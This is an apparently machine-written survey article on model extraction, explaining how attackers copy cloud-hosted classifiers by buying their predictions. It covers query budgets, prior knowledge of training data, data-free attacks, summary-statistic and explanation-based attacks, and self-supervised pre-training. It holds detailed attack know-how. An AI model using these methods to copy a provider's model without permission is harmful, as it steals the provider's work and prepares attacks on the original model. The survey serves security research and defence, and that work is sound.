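# Copying a cloud-hosted machine-learning model with prior knowledge of its training data or architecture

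## How a model behind a paid interface can be copied

In model extraction, also called model stealing, someone copies a machine-learning model (the target model) by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without seeing its inner workings. The copier collects inputs, pays the model's owner for the outputs, and trains a second model (the substitute model) on the input-output pairs. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks on AI systems by what they start from and what they affect or produce. Poisoning uses data to corrupt a model, inversion recovers training data from a model, and extraction uses one model to produce another.

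The number of answers an attacker has to buy depends on what the attacker already has, such as images similar to the target model's training data or the public network the model's owner started with.

### What the service sells

In machine learning as a service, a provider keeps a trained model on its own servers, and customers send inputs over the internet and pay for each answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, distinguish two arrangements. In the first, a platform trains a model on its own data and sells the predictions, usually for common tasks such as face detection. In the second, a third party supplies the data, the platform trains the model, and the third party owns it and can charge others to use it. With Microsoft's Custom Vision, for example, the customer uploads labelled images, ideally about fifty per label, and the service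 fits a classifier to them (Microsoft, *What is Custom Vision?*). Whoever supplied the images knows exactly what the model was trained on, while an outside customer usually has only the product description.

Individual queries are cheap. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists labelling as free for the first 1,000 images in a month, then $1.50 per thousand, and $1.00 per thousand above five million, so 10,000 images cost $13.50. Zhao and colleagues listed prices of $0.30 to $1.50 per thousand queries for seven products from four companies. Some services also cap the number of queries. Microsoft's *Limits and quotas* lists a cap of 10,000 predictions a month for a free Custom Vision account and no monthly cap for a paid one. That monthly cap would stop an attack that needs millions of queries but not one that needs two thousand.

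Services differ in what they return for each query. The output can be a hard label, which names only the top class, or a soft label, which gives a probability for every class. Many services return something in between, such as scores for the few most likely classes. Google Cloud's image labeller, for example, returns up to ten labels by default, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. A few services add an explanation, typically a map of the image regions that most influenced the prediction.

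### From queries to a copy

The attacker first gathers unlabelled inputs, called proxy data. For a flower classifier, these might be flower photographs from the web. The attacker sends a first batch to the target, often chosen at random, records the answers and trains a substitute model on them. The attacker then uses the partly trained substitute to choose the next batch, for example the photographs for which its predictions are least certain. This repeats until the query budget runs out or the copy is good enough. Simpler attacks send all the proxy data at once. Data-free attacks generate artificial inputs instead of collecting real ones, and typically need millions of queries.

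The training step is ordinary supervised learning, with the target's answers in place of human labels. Suppose the target rates a photograph 0.7 cat, 0.2 dog and 0.1 fox, and the substitute currently gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, weights the logarithm of each of the substitute's probabilities by the target's:

−(0.7 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.99

Training adjusts the substitute's weights to reduce this error. The error is lowest, about 0.80, when the substitute gives the same three probabilities as the target. If the service had returned only the word "cat", the error would be −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92, and training would push the substitute towards giving "cat" a probability of 1, without learning the probability the target gave to "dog".

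Developers use much the same method, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. Copying someone else's model can be technically identical to distillation, but it is done without the owner's permission.

### Accuracy and fidelity

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two measures of how good a copy is. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the copy gives the true label. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same label as the target, right or wrong.

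Take ten test photographs, each of a cat or a dog. The target gets the first eight right and the last two wrong. Two attackers have each trained a substitute:

| | Photo 1 | Photos 2–8 | Photos 9–10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | right | right | wrong | 80% | – |
| Substitute A | wrong | right | wrong | 70% | 90% |
| Substitute B | wrong | right | right | 90% | 70% |

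Substitute B is the better classifier, better even than the target, and the worse copy. Substitute A has picked up the target's mistakes.

Accuracy and fidelity can differ only on inputs that the target gets wrong, because agreeing with the target when it is right means being right too. The gap between them therefore cannot exceed the target's error rate, which is 20% in the example, and is small for an accurate target. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier that was 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. With 4,000 queries and plain training on the answers, their substitute reached 86.51% accuracy and 87.37% fidelity.

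Which measure counts depends on the motive. Someone who wants a free classifier wants accuracy. Someone who wants to attack the target wants fidelity, since inputs designed to fool a faithful copy are more likely to fool the original. Zhao and colleagues have the attacker of the target in mind, and they state the goal formally. Given a target O that the attacker can only query, a budget of q queries and a validation set D, a (t, q)-extraction attack must produce a substitute Ô within q queries such that

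fidelity(Ô(D), O(D)) ≥ t.

With t set at 0.9, substitute A passes and substitute B fails.

Measuring fidelity under this definition also takes queries, because the target must answer the validation inputs too. Zhao and colleagues report 1,800 queries for their copy of a Clarifai content filter, and their test set for that service held 2,000 images. In addition, t has a practical ceiling below 1, because training involves chance in the starting weights and the order of the examples. Jagielski and colleagues measured this effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with an attacker who knew the complete training set-up. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of test images. Matching the target's starting weights and example order raised agreement only to 93.7%, because graphics processors' calculations vary slightly from run to run.

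### The first attacks on commercial services

Learning theorists had already studied how to reconstruct simple classifiers from their labels. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to commercial platforms, when Google's minimum price was $0.50 per thousand queries. They noticed that the services returned far more than labels, and showed how much the extra information helped an attacker with "no prior knowledge" of the model's parameters or training data.

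One simple attack solves for the model's parameters directly, without training a copy. A two-class logistic regression multiplies d input numbers x by weights w, adds the products and a constant β, and converts the sum into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x+β)). Inverting the formula gives ln(p/(1−p)) = w·x + β, so each answer gives a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all. For example, a model with two inputs takes three queries. If the point (0, 0) returns 0.731, then β is 1. If (1, 0) returns 0.953, the sum there is about 3 and the first weight is 2. If (0, 1) returns 0.5, the sum is 0 and the second weight is −1.

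The researchers trained models on public data in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML and then extracted them. Extracting two logistic regressions at Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries. Two decision trees at BigML required a different method and took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies matched their targets on every input tested. When a service returned only class labels, without confidence scores, the attacks on neural networks and on regressions with several classes needed up to 100 times as many queries.

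The attacker in these experiments knew more than the phrase "no prior knowledge" suggests. Tramèr and colleagues mostly looked for a substitute of the same type as the target, and some services disclosed the type. Knowing that a model is a logistic regression helps a great deal, because the attacker then only has to find d + 1 numbers.

There is no shortcut for copying deep networks exactly in general. Jagielski and colleagues directly recovered the weights of networks with a single hidden layer, given outputs at very high numerical precision. They also proved that some two-layer networks of width 3k take on the order of p^k queries to copy exactly, where p is the number of values an input feature can have. For 8-bit pixels p is 256, so a network nine units wide can need about 17 million queries. Such a network may return zero everywhere except in one tiny region of the input space, and an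 attacker who doesn't know where that region is has to search for it. An attacker who only wants the copy to match the original on photographs of flowers can skip the search if they have flower photographs.

### What an attacker may know beforehand

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, can do and wants. The most complete one so far, in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), covers attacks that train substitutes of image classifiers. The attacker's capability is the query budget. The goal is accuracy, fidelity or transferability (the share of inputs crafted to fool the substitute that also fool the target). The attacker's knowledge has four parts.

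The most intricate of these is knowledge of the training data, which Oliynyk and colleagues divide into four grades by what the attacker can collect. For a flower classifier, in-distribution data, which they call "original", would be photographs from the same collection as the target's training data. Problem-domain data would be flower photographs from somewhere else. The third grade is pictures of unrelated things, and the lowest is no real pictures at all. Papers differ on where one grade ends and the next begins. If a researcher splits one dataset in half, trains the target on one half and gives the attacker the other, some papers, including Oliynyk and colleagues', count the attacker's half as original data, and others do not. Zhao and colleagues use a coarser division and call anything from a different distribution "out of distribution", including pictures collected to match the target's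 task. Oliynyk and colleagues list that paper under three of their four grades.

The attacker may also know the target's architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged, and build the substitute to match. The form of the target's answers (hard labels, soft labels or explanations) also counts as part of the attacker's knowledge. The fourth part is access to pre-trained weights. Most people who build an image classifier start from a public network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and adapt it. An attacker can start from the same kind of network, as the target's owner may well have done. Oliynyk and colleagues remark that earlier work had overlooked this advantage.

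Oliynyk and colleagues then reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction stated a threat model explicitly. For most, they had to reconstruct the assumptions from the experiments, and some experiments did not follow the paper's stated assumptions. The papers reported especially little about pre-training. Eighteen mention which weights the substitute started from, and seven do so for the target. Leaving pre-training aside, four grades of data, three kinds of answer and a known or unknown architecture make 24 possible situations. A quarter of these had no papers, and none had more than 11. Problem-domain data, which Oliynyk and colleagues think may be the most realistic case for images, had received the least attention of the four grades.

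Query counts from different papers seldom measure the same thing. An attack that needs 2,000 queries may use a better method than one that needs 50,000, or its attacker may have started with better images or a network already trained to recognize images.

### Two meanings of "prior knowledge"

The phrase "prior knowledge" adds to the confusion because Zhao and colleagues use it for information inside the attacker's own unlabelled proxy data. For example, a network can learn how two photographs of roses resemble each other without the label "rose". In self-supervised pre-training, it learns such regularities through tasks made from the images themselves, such as recognising two altered versions of one picture as the same. The attacker does this pre-training before buying any of the target's answers, which Zhao and colleagues call "posterior" knowledge.

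*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses "prior knowledge" to mean access to in-distribution data, measured as a percentage of the target's training set. It describes an attacker by the in-distribution data available, the other data available, and the policy for choosing queries from them. Its central finding is that the in-distribution data matters more than the query policy. This definition covers only which images the attacker holds, whereas Zhao and colleagues define prior knowledge as what the attacker has learned from them.

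An attacker can have one kind of prior knowledge without the other. Someone who has 5,000 of the target's training images and trains a substitute from random weights has prior knowledge only in Shafran and colleagues' sense. Someone who pre-trains a network on 100,000 unrelated images has it only in Zhao and colleagues' sense.

In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave the attacker the target's entire training set of 50,000 images, without labels, both to pre-train on and to choose queries from. At their smallest budget, 1,000 queries, the attacker held 100% of the training images and bought answers for 2% of them. Shafran and colleagues' basic attacker sends every in-distribution image it holds to the target, so the percentage it holds always equals the percentage it queries.

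## Knowing the training data: how closeness of the queries saves queries

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and a useful copy needs to match only the borders near the training data. Querying an input far from the training data helps only if the border there is related to the border near the data.

### Why nearby inputs teach more

Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that takes two numbers, x and y, and separates two classes with a line. The value of x can range from 0 to 100, but in all the real data it is between 20 and 80. In the simplest version, the line is y = αx across the whole range, so the copier only has to find the slope α and can use queries from anywhere.

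Now suppose the owner leaves the border alone between 20 and 80 but puts a different line in each of the two outer stretches. Each new line has a slope and an intercept, so the number of unknowns rises to 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. With two new lines in each stretch, it rises to 1 + 2 × 2 × 2 = 9. Shafran and colleagues put the minimum number of queries for the three versions at 2, 6 and 10. Ordinary customers notice no difference, because all three versions give the same answers on real data. A copier who knows that the data lie between 20 and 80 has only one unknown to find in any version. Without that knowledge, the copier has to find all nine in the third version and cannot tell which eight are useless.

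In this toy example, 60% of random x values fall in the useful range. For images the share is far smaller. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and almost any random choice of them looks like static. Shafran and colleagues estimated the chance that a random image is in-distribution, counting an image as in-distribution if the target's confidence in its top class was above 90%. Their estimate was 0.00001%, or one in ten million, for images and 0.01% for a language task.

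Both figures depend heavily on the temperature setting. A network computes a score for each class, divides the scores by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities. Suppose the top class of ten leads each of the other nine by 6. At the usual temperature of 1, its probability is e⁶/(e⁶ + 9) ≈ 0.98, and at a temperature of 2 it is e³/(e³ + 9) ≈ 0.69. The one-in-ten-million figure holds at temperature 2. At temperature 1, 59% of random images and 45% of random texts passed the same test. Static doesn't resemble CIFAR-10, so neither the one-in-ten-million figure nor the 59% is a good estimate of the chance of hitting the training distribution by luck. But a target can be very confident about static, as the 59% shows, so its confidence is a poor guide to whether a query was close to the training data.

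### What a share of the training data is worth

Shafran and colleagues' CIFAR-10 target was 95.54% accurate. Their basic attacker, who queries only with training images, made a copy that was 79.21% accurate using 10% of them (5,000) and 92.09% accurate using 50%. Copies came closer to the target on MNLI, a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They reached 77.85% with 10% of the training data and 81.94% with 50%, against the target's 83.64%. On two easier tasks, reading house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and classifying sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, 5% of the training data was enough. The CIFAR-10 results hardly changed whether the target network had 18, 34 or 50 layers.

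An attacker with few training images can add other pictures. Shafran and colleagues set the number of queries to the size of the training set, used the available training images first, and filled the rest with static, photos of house numbers or pictures from CIFAR-100, a sister collection with 100 different classes. The extra pictures raised accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% for one with 50%. With 500 training images and 49,500 house numbers, the copy was 75.33% accurate, not far below what 5,000 training images gave on their own. With static instead of house numbers, it was 47.24% accurate. An attacker who already had 5,000 training images gained only about three points from adding static.

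The further the extra pictures were from the training data, the more the form of the answers mattered. When the target returned only hard labels instead of full probabilities, the attacker with 500 training images dropped from 47.24% to 26.43% if the other pictures were static, and from 75.33% to 68.14% if they were house numbers. A plausible reason is that a house number belongs to none of the target's ten classes, so a label such as "ship" gives little information about the picture, while a full set of probabilities shows how the target rates it against every class.

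In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) queried a CIFAR-10 model with images from other datasets instead of its training data. The target was 95.5% accurate, and querying it with CIFAR-100 gave a copy that was 93.5% accurate. The two datasets have no classes in common, but their images look alike because both come from the same larger collection of tiny photographs. Images of house numbers gave a copy that was 66.6% accurate at best, and MNIST, a set of black-and-white handwritten digits, gave one that was 37.2% accurate. When Truong and colleagues blended CIFAR-10 images pixel by pixel with images from one of the other sets, the copy's accuracy fell as the other image's share rose.

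How much the closeness of the queries matters also depends on the task. Truong and colleagues copied a house-number classifier to over 84% accuracy using only random noise as queries. They suggest that reading digits is a simpler task that a network can learn even from random inputs.

Text gives the attacker an easier start than images do. On MNLI, sentences from Wikipedia and random strings of real words both made useful queries, while random strings of letters helped much less. Shafran and colleagues attribute this to shared vocabulary, since any text made of common English words overlaps with the training data, whereas random pixels don't overlap with any photograph.

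### Making the distant answers useless

If distant inputs help only because the target's distant borders are related to the nearby ones, breaking that relation should stop them from helping. Shafran and colleagues tested this by adding a second module to the target, which supplies a false answer when the target's confidence in an input (at temperature 2) is below a threshold. Otherwise the customer gets the real answer.

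The false answers have to look real, or the attacker could discard them. Shafran and colleagues grouped the training images of each class into five clusters and used the centre of each cluster as an anchor point, giving 50 anchors for CIFAR-10. The module finds the anchor nearest to the incoming image, replaces the anchor's class with another according to a fixed shuffle, and returns scores typical of real answers for that other class. Similar images therefore get similar false answers, and the attacker's copy uses part of its capacity to learn boundaries unrelated to the task.

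Copies made with the extra queries were then about as accurate as copies made from the training images alone, and sometimes less accurate. Attackers with few training images lost the most, because they had relied most on the extra queries. The effect was weaker for Wikipedia sentences and strings of real words. The target was often as confident about those as about real MNLI data, so the threshold did not separate them.

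The result supports the explanation, but the module also made the target less accurate. At a threshold of 75%, it gave false answers to 7.4% of genuine test images, and the target's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.4%. Accuracy fell to 84.1% at a threshold of 90% and to 60.4% at 95%. Some of the attacker's genuine training images may also have received false answers at the higher thresholds, so the useless extra queries may not account for the whole loss. Shafran and colleagues present the module as a measuring instrument, not as a defence.

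### An exchange rate between kinds of data

Few attackers hold part of the actual training set. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, compared it with two alternatives at equal budgets. All three of their targets classify CIFAR-10 images and return hard labels only. The attacker draws queries at random from one of three pools of 45,000 images:

- the target's own training data, from CIFAR-10;
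- CINIC-10, a collection with the same ten classes, made largely of shrunken ImageNet photographs;
- pictures from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, made to fit the ten classes.

For a target trained from scratch and 93.61% accurate, the copies had the following fidelity:

| Queries | Original data | Problem-domain data (CINIC-10) | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
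| 5,000 | 88.5% | 82.2% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.0% | 84.7% | 73.4% |
| 20,000 | 92.4% | 87.5% | 76.2% |
| 45,000 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 77.3% |

Comparing the columns shows how many other images it takes to match a given number of original ones. A thousand original images gave 82.5%, and matching that took slightly more than 5,000 CINIC-10 images. The ratios below come from straight-line interpolation between the budgets and cover all three targets: a small network, the 34-layer network in the table above, and the same 34-layer design pre-trained on ImageNet.

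| To match | an attacker needs | Small network | 34 layers, from scratch | 34 layers, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original | CINIC-10 images | 7,500 | 5,500 | 4,500 |
| 5,000 original | CINIC-10 images | 40,000 | 32,000 | 19,000 |
| 1,000 CINIC-10 | generated pictures | 3,500 | 7,500 | 42,000 |
| 1,000 original | generated pictures | over 45,000 | over 45,000 | over 45,000 |

One original image was thus as useful as roughly four to eight CINIC-10 images, but up to a point, since no number of CINIC-10 images in the experiment matched 10,000 originals. Generated images reached their limit much sooner. All 45,000 of them produced a worse copy than 1,000 originals did, and against the pre-trained target, fidelity fell from 72.1% at 5,000 queries to 69.2% at 20,000 before recovering to 74.0%.

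The rates come from a single task, and two features of the set-up affect them. All the copies in these tables started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, which helps most when queries are few. With 1,000 originals, a small copy trained from scratch reached only 51.0% fidelity, while the pre-trained one reached 82.5%. CINIC-10 also includes images from CIFAR-10. If some of those were among the attacker's 45,000, replacing one original would take more non-original images than the table indicates.

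The experiment also shows how an attacker without original data can misjudge a copy, since they would normally test it on a held-out part of their own pool. With 1,000 generated pictures, the copies were at least 93% accurate on other generated pictures but only 66% to 67% accurate on real CIFAR-10 images. With CINIC-10, the test underestimated a copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 89.4%, compared with 71.0% on the attacker's held-out images. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the generated pictures were too simple, and that an attacker does better with data harder than the target's own than with easier data.

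### Generating queries from class names

Oliynyk and colleagues needed only the names of the ten classes to make the pictures, and a classifier includes those names in its output. They turned each name into a short prompt such as "cat photo", with a list of faults for the generator to avoid. Much of the work was in making the pictures varied. The prompt "bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour, so they listed 31 kinds of bird, from ostriches to nuthatches. "Airplane" always produced the same type of aircraft in flight, while "plane" also produced parked ones. Frogs and horses needed prompts that named colours.

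Such choices bring in knowledge beyond the class names. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that subcategories can mislead the copy if the attacker doesn't know which ones the target's training data contain. The generator also brings in knowledge, because the developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on a great many photographs, though the attacker has collected none. That probably explains why a thousand generated pictures gave about 66% fidelity. The limited variety of the pictures would explain why 44,000 more added only 11 points. Using the partly trained copy to choose among the generated pictures raised fidelity at 10,000 queries from 73.4% to 78.6%.

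*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) uses the same kind of generator without class names. Stable Diffusion generates each picture from a compact list of numbers, and the attack searches these lists for pictures on which the target is uncertain between classes. It then queries the target with slight variations of each one. They report 41.5% agreement with a CIFAR-10 target after 2,000 hard-label queries, 68.9% after 10,000 and 83.1% after 100,000.

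These figures may be unreliable. The search looks for answers with high entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, but a hard label always has zero entropy, so it is unclear what guided the search in the hard-label runs. The comparison with earlier work is also hard to believe. In Thesia and Suthar's rerun, Truong and colleagues' attack reaches 85.2% agreement with 100,000 hard labels, but Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million soft-label queries to reach 85% accuracy.

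### Starting with no data

Truong and colleagues' attack starts with no images and no ready-made generator. The attacker trains the substitute at the same time as a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images and at first produces only noise. The target and the substitute both classify each image. Training adjusts the substitute to reduce their disagreement and the generator to increase it. The generator therefore keeps moving towards images on which the substitute still disagrees with the target, whether or not those images look like anything recognisable.

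To train the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes when the pixels change. This depends partly on the target's inner workings, which the attacker can't see, so Truong and colleagues estimate it. They measure the disagreement on an image, shift all the pixels slightly in a random direction, and measure again. If a shift of 0.001 raises the disagreement from 0.500 to 0.502, the slope in that direction is 0.002/0.001 = 2, and the generator should learn to shift its images in that direction.

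Each such estimate costs queries. In every round the attack updates the generator once and the substitute five times. If it tries m random directions per generator update, the share of queries that trains the substitute is

5 / (5 + m + 1),

which is 71% for one direction and 31% for ten. A single direction gives a very crude estimate, but it proved sufficient: the attack reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10.0 million queries with one direction and 20.0 million with ten. The estimate does have to point the right way. When Truong and colleagues reversed it at random half of the time, accuracy never rose above 20%.

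The attack also relies on soft labels, because it compares the raw class scores of the two networks and must recover the service's scores from the probabilities it returns. The logarithm of a probability equals the raw score minus a constant that is the same for every class. In the networks examined, the raw scores averaged almost exactly zero, so subtracting the average of the logarithms from each one recovers the scores. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the logarithms are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, their average is −1.42, and the recovered scores are about 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. Without this correction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.2% instead of 88.1%.

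Reaching that 88.1% took 20 million queries, and 30 million gave 89.9%. On house numbers, 2 million queries were enough to reach 95.2%, compared with the target's 96.2%. Truong and colleagues note that these totals leave out the queries an attacker would use to find good training settings. Shafran and colleagues used the same training set-up, and their attacker reached 92.09% with 25,000 training images, more than Truong and colleagues got from 1,200 times as many artificial ones.

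Later data-free attacks have improved on this without changing the scale much. In Oliynyk and colleagues' comparison for CIFAR-10, the best result with soft labels is 94.02%, which DisGUIDE reached with 20 million queries. With hard labels, the same attack reached 87.93% with 8 million. QUDA, an attack designed to use few queries, reached 70.3% with 100,000, against a target that was only 81.74% accurate.

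### When only summary statistics are known

Many commercial models work on tables, such as patient records or loan applications, where each row is a case and each column a measurement. Privacy rules may keep the rows secret while health agencies and researchers publish averages for the same population. *First to Possess His Statistics* (Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that uses such averages to copy a model.

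An attacker can first use the statistics to learn the scale of each column. Pixels always run from 0 to 255, but columns come in different units, and a model usually rescales them before use. Suppose blood pressure in the training data has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 12, and the model converts each value into its distance from the mean in standard deviations. An attacker who doesn't know this and sends values between 0 and 1 is asking about patients almost six standard deviations below average, so the answers describe no real patient. Tasumi and colleagues' attack instead draws each column from a bell curve with the published mean and variance. If only the minimum and maximum are public, it draws evenly between them, which worked less well on all four of their datasets.

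With 100 queries, or 380 for the largest table, the copies came out as follows:

| Dataset | Columns | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 32 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 98.5% |
| Diabetes | 9 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 94.8% |
| Income (Adult) | 14 | 81.7% | 79.7% | 87.6% |
| Heart arrhythmia | 279 | 64.3% | 47.2% | 55.1% |

With 1,900 queries, the copy of the arrhythmia model reached 59.4% accuracy and 70.4% fidelity. Replacing a tenth of the queries with real rows raised accuracy by about five points on the cancer data with 20 queries and on the arrhythmia data with 380. On the other two datasets, it raised accuracy by less than one point with 100 queries or more.

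On the diabetes and income tables, uniformly random values gave about the same accuracy as values based on the published figures, provided they were within the model's rescaled input range. This suggests that for tables with few columns, the published figures are useful mainly for the scale they provide. On the table with 279 columns, they contributed much more than the scale, and random values gave much lower accuracy.

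These were favourable conditions, because Tasumi and colleagues computed the "public" statistics from a held-out fifth of the same dataset. They also tried copying the diabetes model with statistics from the medical literature, where they found means and variances for only five of the eight measurements, and only for patients with diabetes. Accuracy fell by about 15 points and fidelity by about 30. The copy recognised every diabetic patient but misclassified healthy people, because the published figures didn't cover them.

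The method fails on images. With 37,500 queries to a classifier of handwritten digits, the copy was 35.4% accurate, while an older attack that started from a few real digits reached 82.4%. The method draws each pixel separately, using only that pixel's mean and variance, which don't capture how pixels vary together. The resulting images have the right average brightness at every point but no strokes.

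Quartiles, the three values that divide a column into four equally large groups, are another simple summary, and an attacker can estimate them from a handful of rows. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) arrived at quartiles in *CUTPURSE* by looking at services that explain their predictions. LIME, a common explanation method, reports which range of a measurement counted towards a prediction, for example "rainfall between 65 and 95 mm". An earlier attack used the ends of these ranges to place its next queries. By default, the ends are the quartiles of the data the provider gave the explanation tool, so they depend on the data and not on the model.

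The quartiles help the attacker choose how far to change a value. Say the attacker holds one row with a rainfall of 80 mm and makes new queries by changing one column at a time. Steps of one unit give 79 and 81, which will almost always get the same answer as 80. Stepping just past the quartiles gives 64 and 96, which are much more likely to fall in another region. Magara and colleagues tested this on a table of 17 crops with seven measurements. With 1,000 queries, a copy of a logistic regression had 38.9% fidelity without quartiles and 82.3% with quartiles from the attacker's own rows.

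The attacker needed very few rows. In a controlled test on the same model, quartiles from one row per crop raised fidelity by 40.7 points, and the provider's own quartiles raised it by 40.9. On a table of handwriting measurements, one row per digit gave 12.9 points of a possible 18.6. Across 30 combinations of dataset and model, however, the provider's quartiles added only 6.7 points on average. They barely helped for most models on tables of categories, where an "edge" between two arbitrary codes means nothing, and they lowered fidelity by 10 points for one cancer model. The attacker in these tests also received full probabilities and knew what type of model to train.

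Magara and colleagues then gave the attacker rows from only some of the classes, much as Tasumi and colleagues had statistics only for diabetics. With rows from 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 digits, the attacker's own quartiles still raised fidelity by 20.4 points on average, but the provider's quartiles now raised it by 5.4 points more.

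## Learning from unlabelled data before the first query

An attacker usually has more pictures than the query budget covers. In most of the attacks described so far, a picture helps train the substitute only after the attacker has obtained the target's output for it. Zhao and colleagues also use the pictures that are never sent to the target. Their attacker trains most of the substitute on the whole pool of proxy data, without labels, before the first query.

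### A feature extractor first, a classifier later

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which makes up nearly all of the network, turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. The head, often a single layer, turns the features into a score for each class. Zhao and colleagues' substitute is a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network. Its extractor has about 23.5 million weights and produces 2,048 features per picture, so a single-layer head for ten classes needs only 2,048 × 10 + 10 = 20,490 weights.

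A thousand answers are far too few to determine 23.5 million weights. Many settings of the weights reproduce all thousand answers but disagree with the target on other pictures, a problem known as overfitting. Zhao and colleagues therefore first train the extractor on a task that needs no labels and attach an untrained classifier to it. The attacker then buys answers in batches. After each batch, the attack attaches a new classifier to a fresh copy of the pre-trained extractor and trains the combination on all the answers bought so far. The pre-trained network also helps choose which pictures to send, including those in the first batch.

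Suppose the extractor reduces each photograph to two numbers, and roses land near (1, 5) while daisies land near (5, 1). If the attacker queries the target with one photograph from each group, the two answers are enough to draw a line that correctly labels thousands of other photographs. So few queries are enough only when the groups match the target's classes. If the target sorts roses into healthy and diseased ones, and both kinds land near (1, 5), the attacker also has to retrain the extractor on the target's answers, which takes many more queries.

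### Rebuilding the picture: autoencoders

Zhao and colleagues compare four ways to pre-train the extractor. Two of them are autoencoders, which learn to compress a picture and restore it. An encoder E turns the picture x into a much shorter code, and a decoder D tries to rebuild the picture from the code. Training minimises

d(x, D(E(x))),

where d measures how far the rebuilt picture is from the original. The attacker then keeps the encoder as the feature extractor. If the code for a CIFAR-10 picture has room for only 128 numbers instead of 3,072, the encoder can't pass the picture on unchanged and has to find regularities, such as neighbouring pixels having similar colours. Zhao and colleagues expect this squeeze to remove details that would get in the way of classification.

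The second method, the denoising autoencoder, damages the picture before encoding it, for example by adding noise or covering patches. Training minimises

d(x, D(E(x + δ))),

where δ is the damage and x is still the clean picture. To fill in a covered patch, the network has to learn what usually surrounds such a patch. Language models such as BERT learn in a similar way, by filling in missing words.

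Neither objective rewards the encoder for giving two pictures of birds similar codes. If a bird covers 100 of a picture's 1,024 pixels, about 90% of what the network has to reconstruct is background. A bird and an aeroplane against the same blue sky can therefore get similar codes, and two birds against different backgrounds can get very different ones.

### Telling pictures apart: contrastive learning

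The other two methods train the extractor to recognise altered versions of the same picture. For example, the attacker might turn one photograph of a rose into a greyscale crop and a blurred mirror image. Training makes the features of these two versions more similar to each other and less similar to the features of other photographs.

In SimCLR, the simpler of the two, each training step takes N pictures and makes two views of each, so there are 2N views. Every view has one partner, made from the same picture, and 2(N − 1) negatives, made from the others. The similarity s of two views is the cosine of the angle between their feature lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The loss for one view is

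−ln [ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(s₋/τ)) ],

where s₊ is its similarity to its partner, the sum runs over its similarities s₋ to the negatives, and τ is a temperature that the attacker sets.

For example, with pictures of a rose and a bus and a temperature of 0.5, the first view of the rose might have a similarity of 0.8 to the second view of the rose, and 0.3 and 0.1 to the two views of the bus. Dividing by 0.5 gives 1.6, 0.6 and 0.2, whose exponentials are 4.95, 1.82 and 1.22. The second rose view's share of the total is 4.95/7.99 ≈ 0.62, so the loss is −ln 0.62 ≈ 0.48. An extractor that assigned all three views the same similarity would have a loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If further training raises the second rose view's similarity to 0.9 and lowers those of the bus views to 0 and −0.2, the loss falls to 0.24.

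MoCo, short for momentum contrast, uses a loss of the same form but gets its negatives differently. SimCLR takes them from the current batch, so it needs large batches to have many. MoCo stores the features of pictures from recent batches and reuses them. Stored features go out of date as the extractor changes, so MoCo computes them with a second network, the key encoder, whose weights θₖ follow the main encoder's weights θ_q slowly:

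θₖ ← mθₖ + (1 − m)θ_q.

With m = 0.99, a weight that jumps from 1 to 2 in the main encoder moves only from 1 to 1.01 in the key encoder, so features from a few batches ago are still comparable with new ones.

Both methods make mistakes that labels would prevent. In a pool with ten equally common classes, about a tenth of the negatives belong to the same class as the view they are compared with, but the loss still pushes them away from it. Two photographs of roses probably still end up close together, because the extractor has to ignore differences in framing, sharpness and colour, which make up much of the difference between them.

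The choice of alterations therefore adds prior knowledge. Zhao and colleagues use random crops, colour changes, greyscale, blur and mirror images. Jagielski and colleagues treat the expectation that a shift, rotation or crop should not change an image classifier's answer as part of an attacker's domain knowledge. Such assumptions can be wrong for a particular task. A mirrored "turn left" sign is a "turn right" sign, so an extractor that has learned to ignore mirroring will at first be worse at telling them apart.

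### The results on CIFAR-10 and STL-10

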